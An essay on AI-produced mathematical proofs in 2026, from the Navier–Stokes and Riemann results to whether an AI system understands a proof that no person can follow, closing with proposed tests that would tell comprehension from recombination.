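People absorbed this result even faster than the Jacobian counterexample. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the digested proof appeared on the day OpenAI announced the result. Its nine authors improved the argument and presented it in only a few pages. The AI had balanced the number of primes it used against the growth of the discriminant, but Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough. So people soon understood at least one aspect of the proof better than the AI seems to have, judging by its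 original proof.

Those few pages still become a long proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formalization of 14,831 lines and compares it with one of about 33,000 lines by another system. Both assume the same two older theorems without proof.

A different AI system later reached the same main idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, that produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. Its developers already knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem, but the run still makes it less likely that the insight was unique to OpenAI's model.

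### Longer proofs with human ideas

One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) puts the written proof at 166 pages and the Lean proof at 616,000 lines. About ten thousand AI agents produced them in 88 hours. Soon after the release, Gamburd knew of nobody who had publicly said they had read the whole text. Seven weeks earlier, Buzzard had told Roytburg that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof.

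But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa made the most original choice. The official problem allows an outside force, such as stirring, which most experts leave out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised they might be able to use this force to make the flow break down. Quanta Magazine describes their strategy, which they developed without AI, as a radical departure from the usual methods.

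Two AI-assisted groups then built on their work. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge used several AI models to prove a similar result for fluids without friction, which they announced 12 hours before OpenAI's proof. Gamburd notes that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. So a proof can be long and hard to read even though its main ideas are quick to explain.

OpenAI's achievement was still considerable, because carrying out someone else's strategy can be extremely hard and no person had managed it for these equations. But although the Navier–Stokes proof is longer than the Jacobian counterexample, the extra length doesn't reflect a more original idea.

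Its written and Lean versions also don't contain quite the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares individual steps. One step solves a differential equation for an unknown function in terms of a known one. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses the first m + 4 derivatives of the known function, while the Lean proof uses m + 5. The two versions also estimate an infinite sum in different ways. In another step, concerning the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

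Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is true, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But the written and Lean arguments differ, so we can't infer from the 616,000 lines how much reasoning the 166 pages left out.

They also give a small example of how such a mismatch can arise. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. It failed to translate the proof faithfully, but it did repair it, and repairing a proof is one of the abilities that make up understanding.

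The question of who had the ideas came up again with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of this theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

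Wood had raised a similar concern about the unit distance proof. If a mathematician doesn't cite closely related work, we normally assume they didn't know about it and had the idea independently. We can't assume this about an AI system trained on much of the literature, so missing citations can make an AI result look more original than it is.

### When is recombination original?

Recombination means building a proof by joining known results and methods. Wiles also joined theories that other people had developed, so reuse alone doesn't show that an AI system lacks insight. It isn't evidence of insight either, because most combinations are useless. A thousand known methods form 499,500 pairs, and a pair picked at random would rarely be useful.

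Recombining known ideas can be original because it makes a new link. The unit distance proof links towers of number systems to distances in the plane, although Erdős's grid had already connected the problem with number theory. The use of theta lifts in the Riemann proof is probably a stronger example. A result can also be original because it contains a new object, such as the Jacobian map, even if every technique used to explain that object is old.

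A third possibility is a choice that experts would not have made. Trying to disprove Erdős's conjecture was one such choice, and letting the number system grow was another. For Navier–Stokes, people made the corresponding choice, which was to take the outside force seriously. A new link, a new object or an unexpected choice may take one line to state, even if the proof that it works is long.

Many observers think AI systems mainly extend known methods. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a Nature feature from May 21, describes the systems as "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the major results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

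In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a more detailed version in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). AI models know a huge amount of mathematics and work fast, so they can make many failed attempts. This suits problems where the best strategy is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. People may still be better at sensing which approaches deserve more effort. ChatGPT often told Gowers that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

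When he first heard about the unit distance result, he misunderstood the news and believed that AI had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, because he expected a proof to need a major new idea. The next morning he learned that AI had disproved the conjecture and felt relieved, since he could imagine a computer finding a disproof by trying many things and getting lucky.

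But several specialists saw originality in that disproof. Noga Alon called the use of number theory "elegant and clever" and noted that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. Shankar concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Gowers himself would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ on how much it matters that an idea looks natural afterwards. Gowers reports that experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decide that a suitable person could have found it with a small hint. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His warning could also apply to van den Essen's derivation, in which every step looks simple once we know where it leads.

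The experts' initial surprise is good evidence that an idea was original. It is weaker evidence of deep understanding, because experts can also be surprised by a result they had stopped looking for. Most of them believed Erdős's conjecture, so few had tried hard to disprove it.

Gowers had earlier suggested a measure that separates the two better than proof length does. It is roughly the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, adjusted for the time this takes. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later hint, from Sawin, is to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the series for the best human work on a related problem about distances.

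Nobody has calculated this measure for a real theorem, and it depends on what the experts already know. Some short hints are also very surprising, and Gowers would count those as longer than they are. But padding, copied lemmas and missing library results don't affect the measure, because an expert doesn't need hints about any of them.

Gowers says he would be confident that AI had caught up with people on a much wider range of problems if it produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That solution used a completely unexpected method, which mathematicians quickly applied elsewhere. The Jacobian map was as surprising but came without a method, while the unit distance proof used a method that combined familiar tools. The Riemann proof came three months after Gowers's post and is harder to dismiss, since it isn't a counterexample and other mathematicians have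 already extended its method.

### Comparing the results

How quickly people absorb a result depends on more than its length. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements a person needs to read make up only 0.26% of the code. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about one of the results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about when an algebra built from a group determines that group.

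The statement of that result is only 223 lines long, but it contains 22 specially written definitions, and few people know both Lean and this area of mathematics well enough to judge them. The unit distance proof, by contrast, came with an explanation by nine experts. Kallel and El Louadi think the explanation made the difference, though they compare only two cases.

The Jacobian and unit distance results show that an AI result can be original without being long. But the table below covers only a few famous results, so it can't establish a correlation between length and originality. Counterexamples are also often shorter than proofs, although the Navier–Stokes counterexample is long. And a short result may come from a very long unpublished search.

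| Result | Length | Where the main idea came from | How fast people absorbed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample, July | Three polynomials | A new map found with Claude, by an unclear route | Checked within a day or so, explained within four days |
| Invariant subspace counterexample, December | 5 pages | An internal Anthropic model, with its debt to earlier work still unclear | Too recent to judge |
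| Unit distance disproof, May | A few pages after digestion, or 14,831 to 33,000 lines of Lean | Known number theory, with an unexpected choice by OpenAI's model | Digested version on the day of the announcement |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, September | 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's use of an outside force | No publicly known reader of the full text soon after release |

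## If no person can follow a proof, does the system that wrote it understand it?

A specialist with enough time could presumably read all 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, even if nobody has. Gamburd contrasts it with proofs he expects AI to produce before long, which would have so many cases and connections that nobody could follow one in a lifetime.

### The case for yes

The argument that the system understands its proof begins with how we judge people. Suppose a mathematician keeps proving theorems that nobody else could prove. Experts can't follow her proofs, but a computer checks each one and never finds a mistake. We would conclude that she sees something the experts don't, because she can't have copied proofs that nobody else had, and luck doesn't produce thousands of lemmas that fit together. It seems unfair not to conclude the same about an AI system.

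But we draw that conclusion about her because people have limited memory and reason slowly, so a person who reaches a deep result has almost certainly understood a good deal on the way. As Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), mathematicians break proofs into intermediate results so that they don't have to hold too much logic in their heads at once. A machine can hold far more, so it may be able to reach a correct result that it doesn't understand and no person can follow. Chess provides an example.

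### Chess endings that nobody can explain

An endgame table lists every chess position with only a few pieces and gives the result of perfect play from each. Programs compute these tables by working backwards, which is easier to see in a simpler game. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

- With no counters left, the player to move has already lost.
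- With 1 or 2, the player to move can take them all and win.
- With 3, every move leaves the opponent with 1 or 2, so the player to move loses.
- With 4 or 5, the player to move can leave 3 and win.

A program could carry on to a million counters and then play perfectly from any pile up to that size. A person who looks at the first few results may notice that the losing piles are the multiples of 3. This is because you can take two counters when your opponent takes one, and one when they take two, so each pair of turns removes exactly 3. Someone who sees this can replace a million entries with one sentence. If the rules change to let players take up to three counters, they can also work out at once that the losing piles are now the multiples of 4, while the program would have to compute a new list.

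For chess, the program first marks every position that is checkmate. It then marks every position from which one side can force a marked position, and repeats this until no more can be marked. In 2012 a group at Moscow State University finished the tables for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The longest forced win in them takes about 550 moves.

Grandmasters can't explain these very long wins. For hundreds of moves the winning side seems to shuffle its pieces without making progress, and nobody has found a rule behind the moves like the one for the counters. Ken Thompson's table also showed in 1983 that two bishops win against a knight, although endgame books had said since 1851 that the knight could draw by setting up a certain defence.

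An endgame table contains correct arguments that the best players can't follow. Yet nobody credits the table, or the program that computed it, with understanding chess. So we can't infer that an author understands an argument just because it is correct and experts can't follow it.

### Where the analogy fails

The seven-piece tables cover a finite number of positions, more than 400 trillion, whereas the zeta function has infinitely many nontrivial zeros. Computers have checked over ten trillion of these zeros and found that all have real part ½, but no amount of such checking could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

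A system also could not find the proof by trying every possible text, because there are far too many texts of even 200 characters. It has to skip nearly all of them. The endgame program checks every possibility, so it does not need a way to tell which moves are promising. Choosing well among possible approaches is a large part of what we mean when we say a mathematician understands a subject.

This partly supports answering yes. A system that solves a famous open problem probably has some grasp of the mathematics that an endgame program lacks. But the evidence for that grasp is that the system made good choices, not that people can't follow the result, and Alpöge made some of the choices in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

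A proof can also be hard to follow because of its style. Li and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why people find AI proofs difficult to interpret. In their experiment with Euclid's *Elements*, the results cited in AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to those cited in other AI proofs as to those cited in Euclid's. Readers used to human proofs may struggle with an unfamiliar style even when the mathematics is elementary.

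### Speed, memory and search

A system might understand such a proof, but it could also have written it without understanding it, because memory, speed and search can take it further than people can follow. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens, according to Hong (2026) in *“AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협”⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*. Someone who read 20,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need over 3,000 years to read them all, so nobody could follow the whole record even if every line were school algebra.

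This answer can become an excuse for never crediting a machine with understanding. Memory and speed are part of human expertise too. A professor remembers more examples than a student and rejects bad ideas faster. If a system can explain, simplify and repair a proof, we shouldn't deny that it understands the proof just because it needed an enormous memory to do so.

Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a way to settle such cases in *Understanding Proofs* (2008). He suggests that we think of understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can usually do most of the following:

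- fill in the details when a sceptic asks for them;
- give an outline, and separate the key steps from the routine ones;
- point to where the proof uses each assumption, and give an example of what goes wrong without it;
- put the argument in different terms, or generalise it.

The endgame table does well on the first of these, because it contains the winning reply to any move a sceptic suggests for the defender. It offers nothing for the others. Avigad's approach therefore explains why we don't credit the table with understanding, without assuming that no machine could understand anything.

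We judge whether students understand a proof by what they can do with it, and a student who feels sure but can't answer any questions doesn't pass. One could object that these abilities are only signs of understanding, and that understanding itself is an inner experience of insight, but we can't observe that experience in other people either.

In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) give a narrower account, in which understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. This also fits the endgame tables, because nobody planned the 550-move win. Parts of some AI proofs may likewise have no plan behind them, because the system tried things until Lean accepted one. In that case, neither people nor the system could understand those parts, and people's failure to follow the proof wouldn't mean they were missing anything.

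### Can we know a theorem from a proof we can't follow?

Soon after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, philosophers began discussing proofs that no person can follow. They mostly asked what the proof's readers could know, rather than what the computer understood.

Thomas Tymoczko opened the debate in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, and that the proof of the four-colour theorem wasn't, because nobody could go through the computer's part. To accept the theorem, they had to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true results. As Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Tymoczko saw this assumption as a claim about how reliable a piece of equipment is, which we can learn only from experience. He concluded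 that we know the four-colour theorem the way we know the result of an experiment.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius named Simon proves many theorems for them, and at first they can check his work. Later his proofs become too long to check, but they trust him so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was much the same appeal to authority.

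Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. Suppose you prove a lemma in the morning and use it in the afternoon. You rely on your memory, but you aren't doing an experiment on your brain, and your proof doesn't need an assumption that your memory is reliable. You are entitled to trust your memory unless you have a reason not to. Burge argued that Appel and Haken could trust their program in the same way, because it did steps that they understood and could in principle have carried out themselves.

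Burge didn't extend this to a genius whose explanations nobody can understand. If such a genius has always been right, we have good reason to expect the next claim to be right too, but only in the way we expect the sun to rise. Duede and Davey think language models are like this genius, because nobody can say what procedure a trained model follows. A proof checker is different, because people know exactly which rules it applies. Duede and Davey therefore conclude that if a checker accepts an AI proof, we can know the theorem by reason alone, even if we can't follow the system or the proof.

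Tymoczko and Burge agree that we can know a theorem even if no person ever thought through its proof, and they disagree only about what kind of knowledge it is. Some readers may still find the comparison with memory strained when the proof has 17 million lines.

Their examples are more useful for the question of whether an author understands a proof. Simon presumably understands his proofs, and so does Burge's genius, but the endgame program doesn't. In all three cases, people receive correct arguments that they can't follow, so they can't infer from their own inability to follow an argument whether its author understands it.

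### Knowing that and knowing why

Knowing *that* a theorem is true takes little reading once Lean has checked the proof. In the August release that Kallel and El Louadi measured, the statements a person has to read total 56,901 bytes, which is about twenty printed pages and 0.263% of the size of the proofs.

Those pages are hard to read, though. They introduce 218 new definitions to support 38 theorem statements, although Mathlib already has versions of some of these notions. The statement of one computer science result includes its own definition of a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. An expert has to compare each definition with the usual one. No program can do all of this checking, because it would need a formal version of the original question to compare with, and someone would have to check that version too.

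OpenAI could also have lowered the 0.263% by padding the proofs. The figure measures how much a person has to read to know what OpenAI proved, which has little to do with how much there is to understand.

Knowing *why* a theorem is true is harder. Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. He compared this with beginners who use a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want a list of answers.

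*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important, including the method that others later used.

Understanding can also come without a proof. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the gaps between successive cubes, then at the gaps between those gaps:

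- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Gaps between the gaps: 12, 18, 24

The next row is 6, 6. He found by experiment that taking repeated differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row like this, with every entry equal to 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, but he later understood the school topic of difference sequences much better than he would have otherwise.

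An explanation of why a theorem is true may be far shorter than its proof. According to Thurston, one specialist can often explain the solution to a significant problem to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour in a talk and 15 or 20 pages in a paper, which other specialists may need days to read. In conversation, specialists can use gestures, pictures and questions, while the writer of a paper has to turn ideas into symbols that the reader then turns back into ideas.

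An AI system that relies on Lean could also know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Or it could have an explanation and leave it out, as Claude left its argument about counting zeros out of the Fermat proof. The system could produce an unreadable text in either case.

### Is an unreadable text a proof at all?

De Toffoli and Duede (December 2026) object to calling such a text a proof. They argue that a proof in the full sense must be intelligible, shareable between mathematicians, and a source of insight. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, so mathematicians didn't need to state these conditions separately.

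Their best argument is about trust. Mathematicians often take each other's word for a result, but a proof means they don't have to, because in principle anyone can check it alone. Nobody can check 17 million lines of Lean this way. People can only run a program and accept its output, which looks more like trusting a witness than following an argument.

Weatherall and Wolfson give some support to this view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that a proof can be valuable as a source of knowledge even if nobody could formalize it as it stands, and that a formalizable proof may lack that value.

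The idea that a proof must be surveyable goes back at least to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Büttner, in *Surveyability and mathematical certainty* (2017), takes him to mean that we can call something a proof only if people can agree, just by looking, whether it has the right structure. Büttner objects that we don't use the word "proof" this way. This is fair against Wittgenstein, but De Toffoli and Duede can answer that they are proposing an ideal for mathematics, not describing how people use the word.

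The Riemann hypothesis example creates a more serious difficulty. On November 20 the Lean files gave people almost no insight, but by December 1 Jack Thorne was explaining the argument to an audience in Cambridge. It would be odd if the files had become a proof in between without anyone changing them. A better description is that they contained an argument that people later learned to express intelligibly. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this and say that only the intelligible version is a proof.

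Even if they are right, it wouldn't follow that the system lacks understanding, because their conditions concern what people get from a text. A brilliant mathematician who writes terribly might produce something that gives nobody any insight. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only a residue of the work. He treats whether a machine could have an understanding of its own as a separate and real question, which his essay doesn't try to answer.

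### Who understands a proof by thousands of agents?

If a system understands a proof, it may not be obvious which part of the system understands it. About ten thousand agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, and their 2.7 million messages averaged only about 270 per agent. When dozens of agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, each could use another's result without reading its proof. Perhaps none of them could have explained the whole argument.

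Large human collaborations are often in the same position. Very few people have understood the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but group theorists have found and repaired a gap in it and written much of a shorter version. Together they have many of the abilities Avigad describes, because they know each other's results and whom to ask. It would be inconsistent to say that they understand the proof collectively but that a team of agents can't understand one that way.

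Burge's argument about memory supports the same conclusion. Duede and Davey apply it to a mathematician's written notes as well as memory. If notes can be part of one person's reasoning, a shared record of theorems could be part of the reasoning of a team of people or agents.

A team can finish a proof without understanding it. For the team to understand it, someone has to know how the parts fit together. Daniel Gorenstein did much of this for the classification of the finite simple groups. In the AI projects, people had already supplied much of the overall plan: Wiles for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the Navier–Stokes equations.

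AI agents also differ from human collaborators in that they are often copies of one model. If a group theorist retires, a colleague may take years to learn the same material. A new copy of the model starts with the same general knowledge as the old one and needs only the project's records. One agent may therefore be able to piece together an overview afterwards more easily than a person could, if the records are good enough.

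If we credit understanding to a team of agents, we should compare that team with a team of people. Showing that ten thousand agents know more about a proof than one number theorist does would prove little. To show superhuman comprehension, the agents would have to understand the proof better than the leading specialists working together, with time to read and discuss it.

### Digestion

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They write that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, they say, the solution of a famous problem was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians then simplified until students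 could learn them.

"Certain" is too strong even for human proofs, since the solution of the four-colour problem gave people fairly little insight into why the theorem is true. But a solution was usually a reliable sign of insight, because people rarely solved such problems without new ideas. If AI systems can solve them in other ways, a solution becomes weaker evidence of insight, though the letter doesn't estimate how much weaker.

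Stanislav Smirnov, another of the medallists, told China Newsweek (2026), in *数学在被毁灭？*, that AI companies tend to produce lengthy proofs of famous conjectures, but the ideas that might come from exploring those conjectures could matter more. He compared AI to a mechanical digger at an archaeological site, which is faster than people with hand tools but may destroy what they came to find.

Gowers agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. He is one of the mathematicians who want to understand in order to solve problems, rather than solve problems in order to understand, and he didn't want to tell others like him that their attitude was wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was more critical in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested.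 It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof, but he thinks this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding.

Tao had already described that work in a July lecture, which he published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He lists five stages: someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally it becomes part of the standard theory. At the last stage a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the most valuable stage and the one AI is least able to speed up. He expects AI proofs to pile up at every stage, because systems can produce them faster than people can absorb them.

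Good prose doesn't guarantee that readers will digest a proof. Tao notes that AI systems often dwell on trivial points and hurry through the most interesting ones. Even when their writing improves, it may be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of which steps they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and these help readers see where to slow down. When Tao was young, he struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he says is how he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking.

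Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no person could properly explain it, even if it had been formally checked. His position is close to De Toffoli and Duede's, but it concerns what mathematicians should accept, not what an AI system understands.

Digestion can still provide evidence about the system. The abilities Avigad associates with understanding include finding a proof's key steps, simplifying it and explaining it, and an endgame program can do none of these. McBurnett describes how quickly this work began after the Riemann proof, much of it with AI. For example, Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps still taken on trust. Because he directed the work, the account is better evidence of what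 he and Claude could understand together than of what Claude understood by itself.

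## Which tests could tell understanding from verbose recombination?

Mathematics lecturers already have to test whether students who can write down a proof understand it. According to İnam, Uğurel and Boz Yaman, they usually ask students to repeat the proof or apply it to a similar theorem, which depends more on memory than on comprehension. A language model remembers far more text than any student, so such an exam would show even less about whether a model understands the proof.

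Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, set out a better way to test students. Their model has seven types of question. Three concern individual lines of a proof:

- what a term or statement means;
- what role a statement plays in the logic, for example whether it is an assumption or a conclusion;
- why a claim follows from earlier ones.

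The other four concern the proof as a whole:

- what its main ideas are;
- how it divides into parts;
- how its method carries over to another problem;
- how it works in a particular example.

The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) describes multiple-choice questions based on this model for a third-year analysis course. Students found them quite hard and averaged about 75%.

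Mejia-Ramos and colleagues also note two abilities that mathematicians had mentioned but education researchers had not yet discussed. These are recognising where a proof stops being routine and recognising why the obvious approach fails. Both matter a lot for a proof of 17 million lines, where nearly everything is routine.

### Why a good exam for people can fail on AI

A project to develop such tests began by interviewing mathematics students about open-ended questions, then used their answers to write later versions of the tests (summary on Grantome). This makes sense for students because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who passes an exam covering the common misunderstandings probably has none of them.

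Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that this reasoning may not hold for AI. A person who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haikus incorrectly, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can recognise and write them. A model might define a haiku perfectly and still get the syllables wrong when writing one. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

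The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example that met given conditions and editing one as required. Guessing would misclassify 50% of examples, and the models misclassified about 28%. The paper doubles this error rate, so that 100% means guessing. When a model had also classified several examples correctly, its later answers were only modestly more reliable.

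The failure rates are out of date, because the models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the systems that wrote the proofs of 2026. The concepts tested also didn't involve proofs. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, and mathematicians have noticed something similar. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that models had subtle, original ideas but also made basic errors that almost nobody with mathematical training would make.

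A test for an AI system should rely on more than one kind of answer. It should check whether the system can apply what it says, preferably to a case it hasn't seen.

### A protocol for Euclid's proof

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show what such a test would involve. The system receives this version:

1. Take any finite list of primes.
2. Multiply them to get P, and let N = P + 1.
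3. N is greater than 1, so some prime q divides it.
4. If q were on the list, it would divide both P and N, and therefore their difference, 1. No prime does that.
5. So q is not on the list, and no finite list contains every prime.

One test is to drop a hypothesis and ask which step of the proof fails. For example, the examiner replaces the whole numbers with the fractions whose denominators are odd in lowest terms, such as 2, 1/3 and 4/5. One number divides another in this system if the quotient also belongs to it.

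The answer is step 3. If the list contains only 2, then N = 3. But 3 divides 1 in this system, because 1/3 belongs to it, so 3 behaves like 1 and has no prime factors. The only prime is 2, apart from its multiples by numbers that divide 1. Step 4 is still valid, but an AI that has only learned the wording of the proof might well choose it because the contradiction appears there.

The examiner should also drop an assumption the proof doesn't need. If the list may contain any positive whole numbers, prime or not, every step still works. If the list is 4 and 9, for example, N is 37, a prime that isn't on the list. A system that names a faulty step here is guessing which answer the examiner expects.

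A tester can **plant an error** by changing step 2 to N = P + 2 and step 4 to say that q would divide 2, "which is impossible". Step 4 is then wrong because q can be 2, which divides 2. For the list 2, 3, 5, N is 32, whose only prime factor is 2.

A system that understands the proof should also be able to repair it. Leaving 2 off the list makes N odd, so q is odd and can't divide 2. The proof then shows that there are infinitely many odd primes. A more famous mistake is to claim that N itself must be prime, which fails for the first six primes because 30,031 = 59 × 509. That mistake would make a poor test because the model has probably seen it many times in training.

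One test is to change the theorem, for example by asking for a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder other than 1 when divided by 7. Given any finite list of such primes with product P, let N = 7P − 1, which leaves remainder 6. If all the prime factors of N left remainder 1, N would too. So at least one leaves a different remainder, and it can't be on the list because it would then divide 7P − N = 1.

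The examiner then asks which numbers can replace 7. Any whole number above 2 works. For 2, N leaves remainder 1 and the argument fails. The result is also false in that case, because 2 is the only prime that doesn't leave remainder 1 when divided by 2.

A question that is easier to get wrong is whether the same method proves that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The obvious adaptation, changing a few signs to get N = 4P + 1, fails because N need not have a prime factor that leaves remainder 1. If P is 5, N is 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. The theorem is true, but its proof needs another idea.

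Each question should go to a fresh copy of the system, which can't see the earlier answers. The system must pick the faulty step from five or answer that nothing is wrong, so a blind guess is right one time in six, and three blind guesses are all right one time in 216. A leading model of 2026 would probably pass the whole protocol, because textbooks have explained this theorem so often. To learn much, we would have to apply the method to a proof that nobody has explained yet.

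### Eight tests for a long proof

| The system has to | If it understands the proof | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the proof | It finds a more direct argument or a lemma worth reusing | It deletes unused lines and compresses the code |
| Summarise it in a sentence, a page and ten pages | The same central idea appears at every length | The emphasis shifts, or the versions conflict |
| Say which step fails without a given hypothesis | It names the step and gives an example, or says that none fails | It chooses a step where the hypothesis is mentioned |
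| Find planted errors | It explains and repairs them | It objects to odd wording and accepts fluent mistakes |
| Name the hard step in advance | Most of the later work is where it predicted | Its prediction is little better than chance |
| Prove an unpublished variant | It adapts the idea and notices where it stops working | It repeats the old proof with new symbols |
| Trace the source of each key idea | It says what the source proved and why that applies | It lists loosely related papers |
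| Explain the proof to experts | They solve new problems better than experts given only the proof | They do no better |

In a **shortening** test, a system tries to make its proof shorter. Everyone has to use the same version of Mathlib, or a system could shorten its proof by citing lemmas that other people have just added. A program that follows fixed rules should shorten the proof first, so that the system gets credit only for further cuts. Search is the main confounder, because a model with thousands of attempts can find a shorter proof without knowing why it works. Examiners should therefore limit attempts. They should also measure the size of the proof term and how long Lean takes to check it, since a shorter file isn't always a simpler proof.

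AI systems have shortened many proofs, but usually over many attempts or by working with people. Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that models sometimes found a simpler proof than the one in his lecture notes.

**Summarising.** Separate copies of the system write the three summaries, and examiners check whether they agree. Human graders can also compare summaries in pairs and pick the better one, which is easier than marking each separately. In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) used this method for summaries of a given proof and found robust evidence that the results were reliable and valid.

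A model may explain a proof by repeating someone else's summary, and for Wiles's proof it could draw on thirty years of surveys. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, was a better test because nobody had explained it. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one of the main components guarantees, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper.

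That ability is useful and close to what a good summary requires, but it doesn't show whether the model knew why the component works. Moshkovitz was still hoping for a proof with a more natural construction.

Examiners can ask a system which steps of a proof fail when a hypothesis is dropped. If the proof is written in Lean, they can check part of the answer by deleting the hypothesis, recompiling the code and seeing which lines fail. The system must answer without access to Lean, since otherwise it could do the same. Recompiling shows only where this particular proof breaks. To show that the theorem itself needs the hypothesis, the system has to find a counterexample to the version without it.

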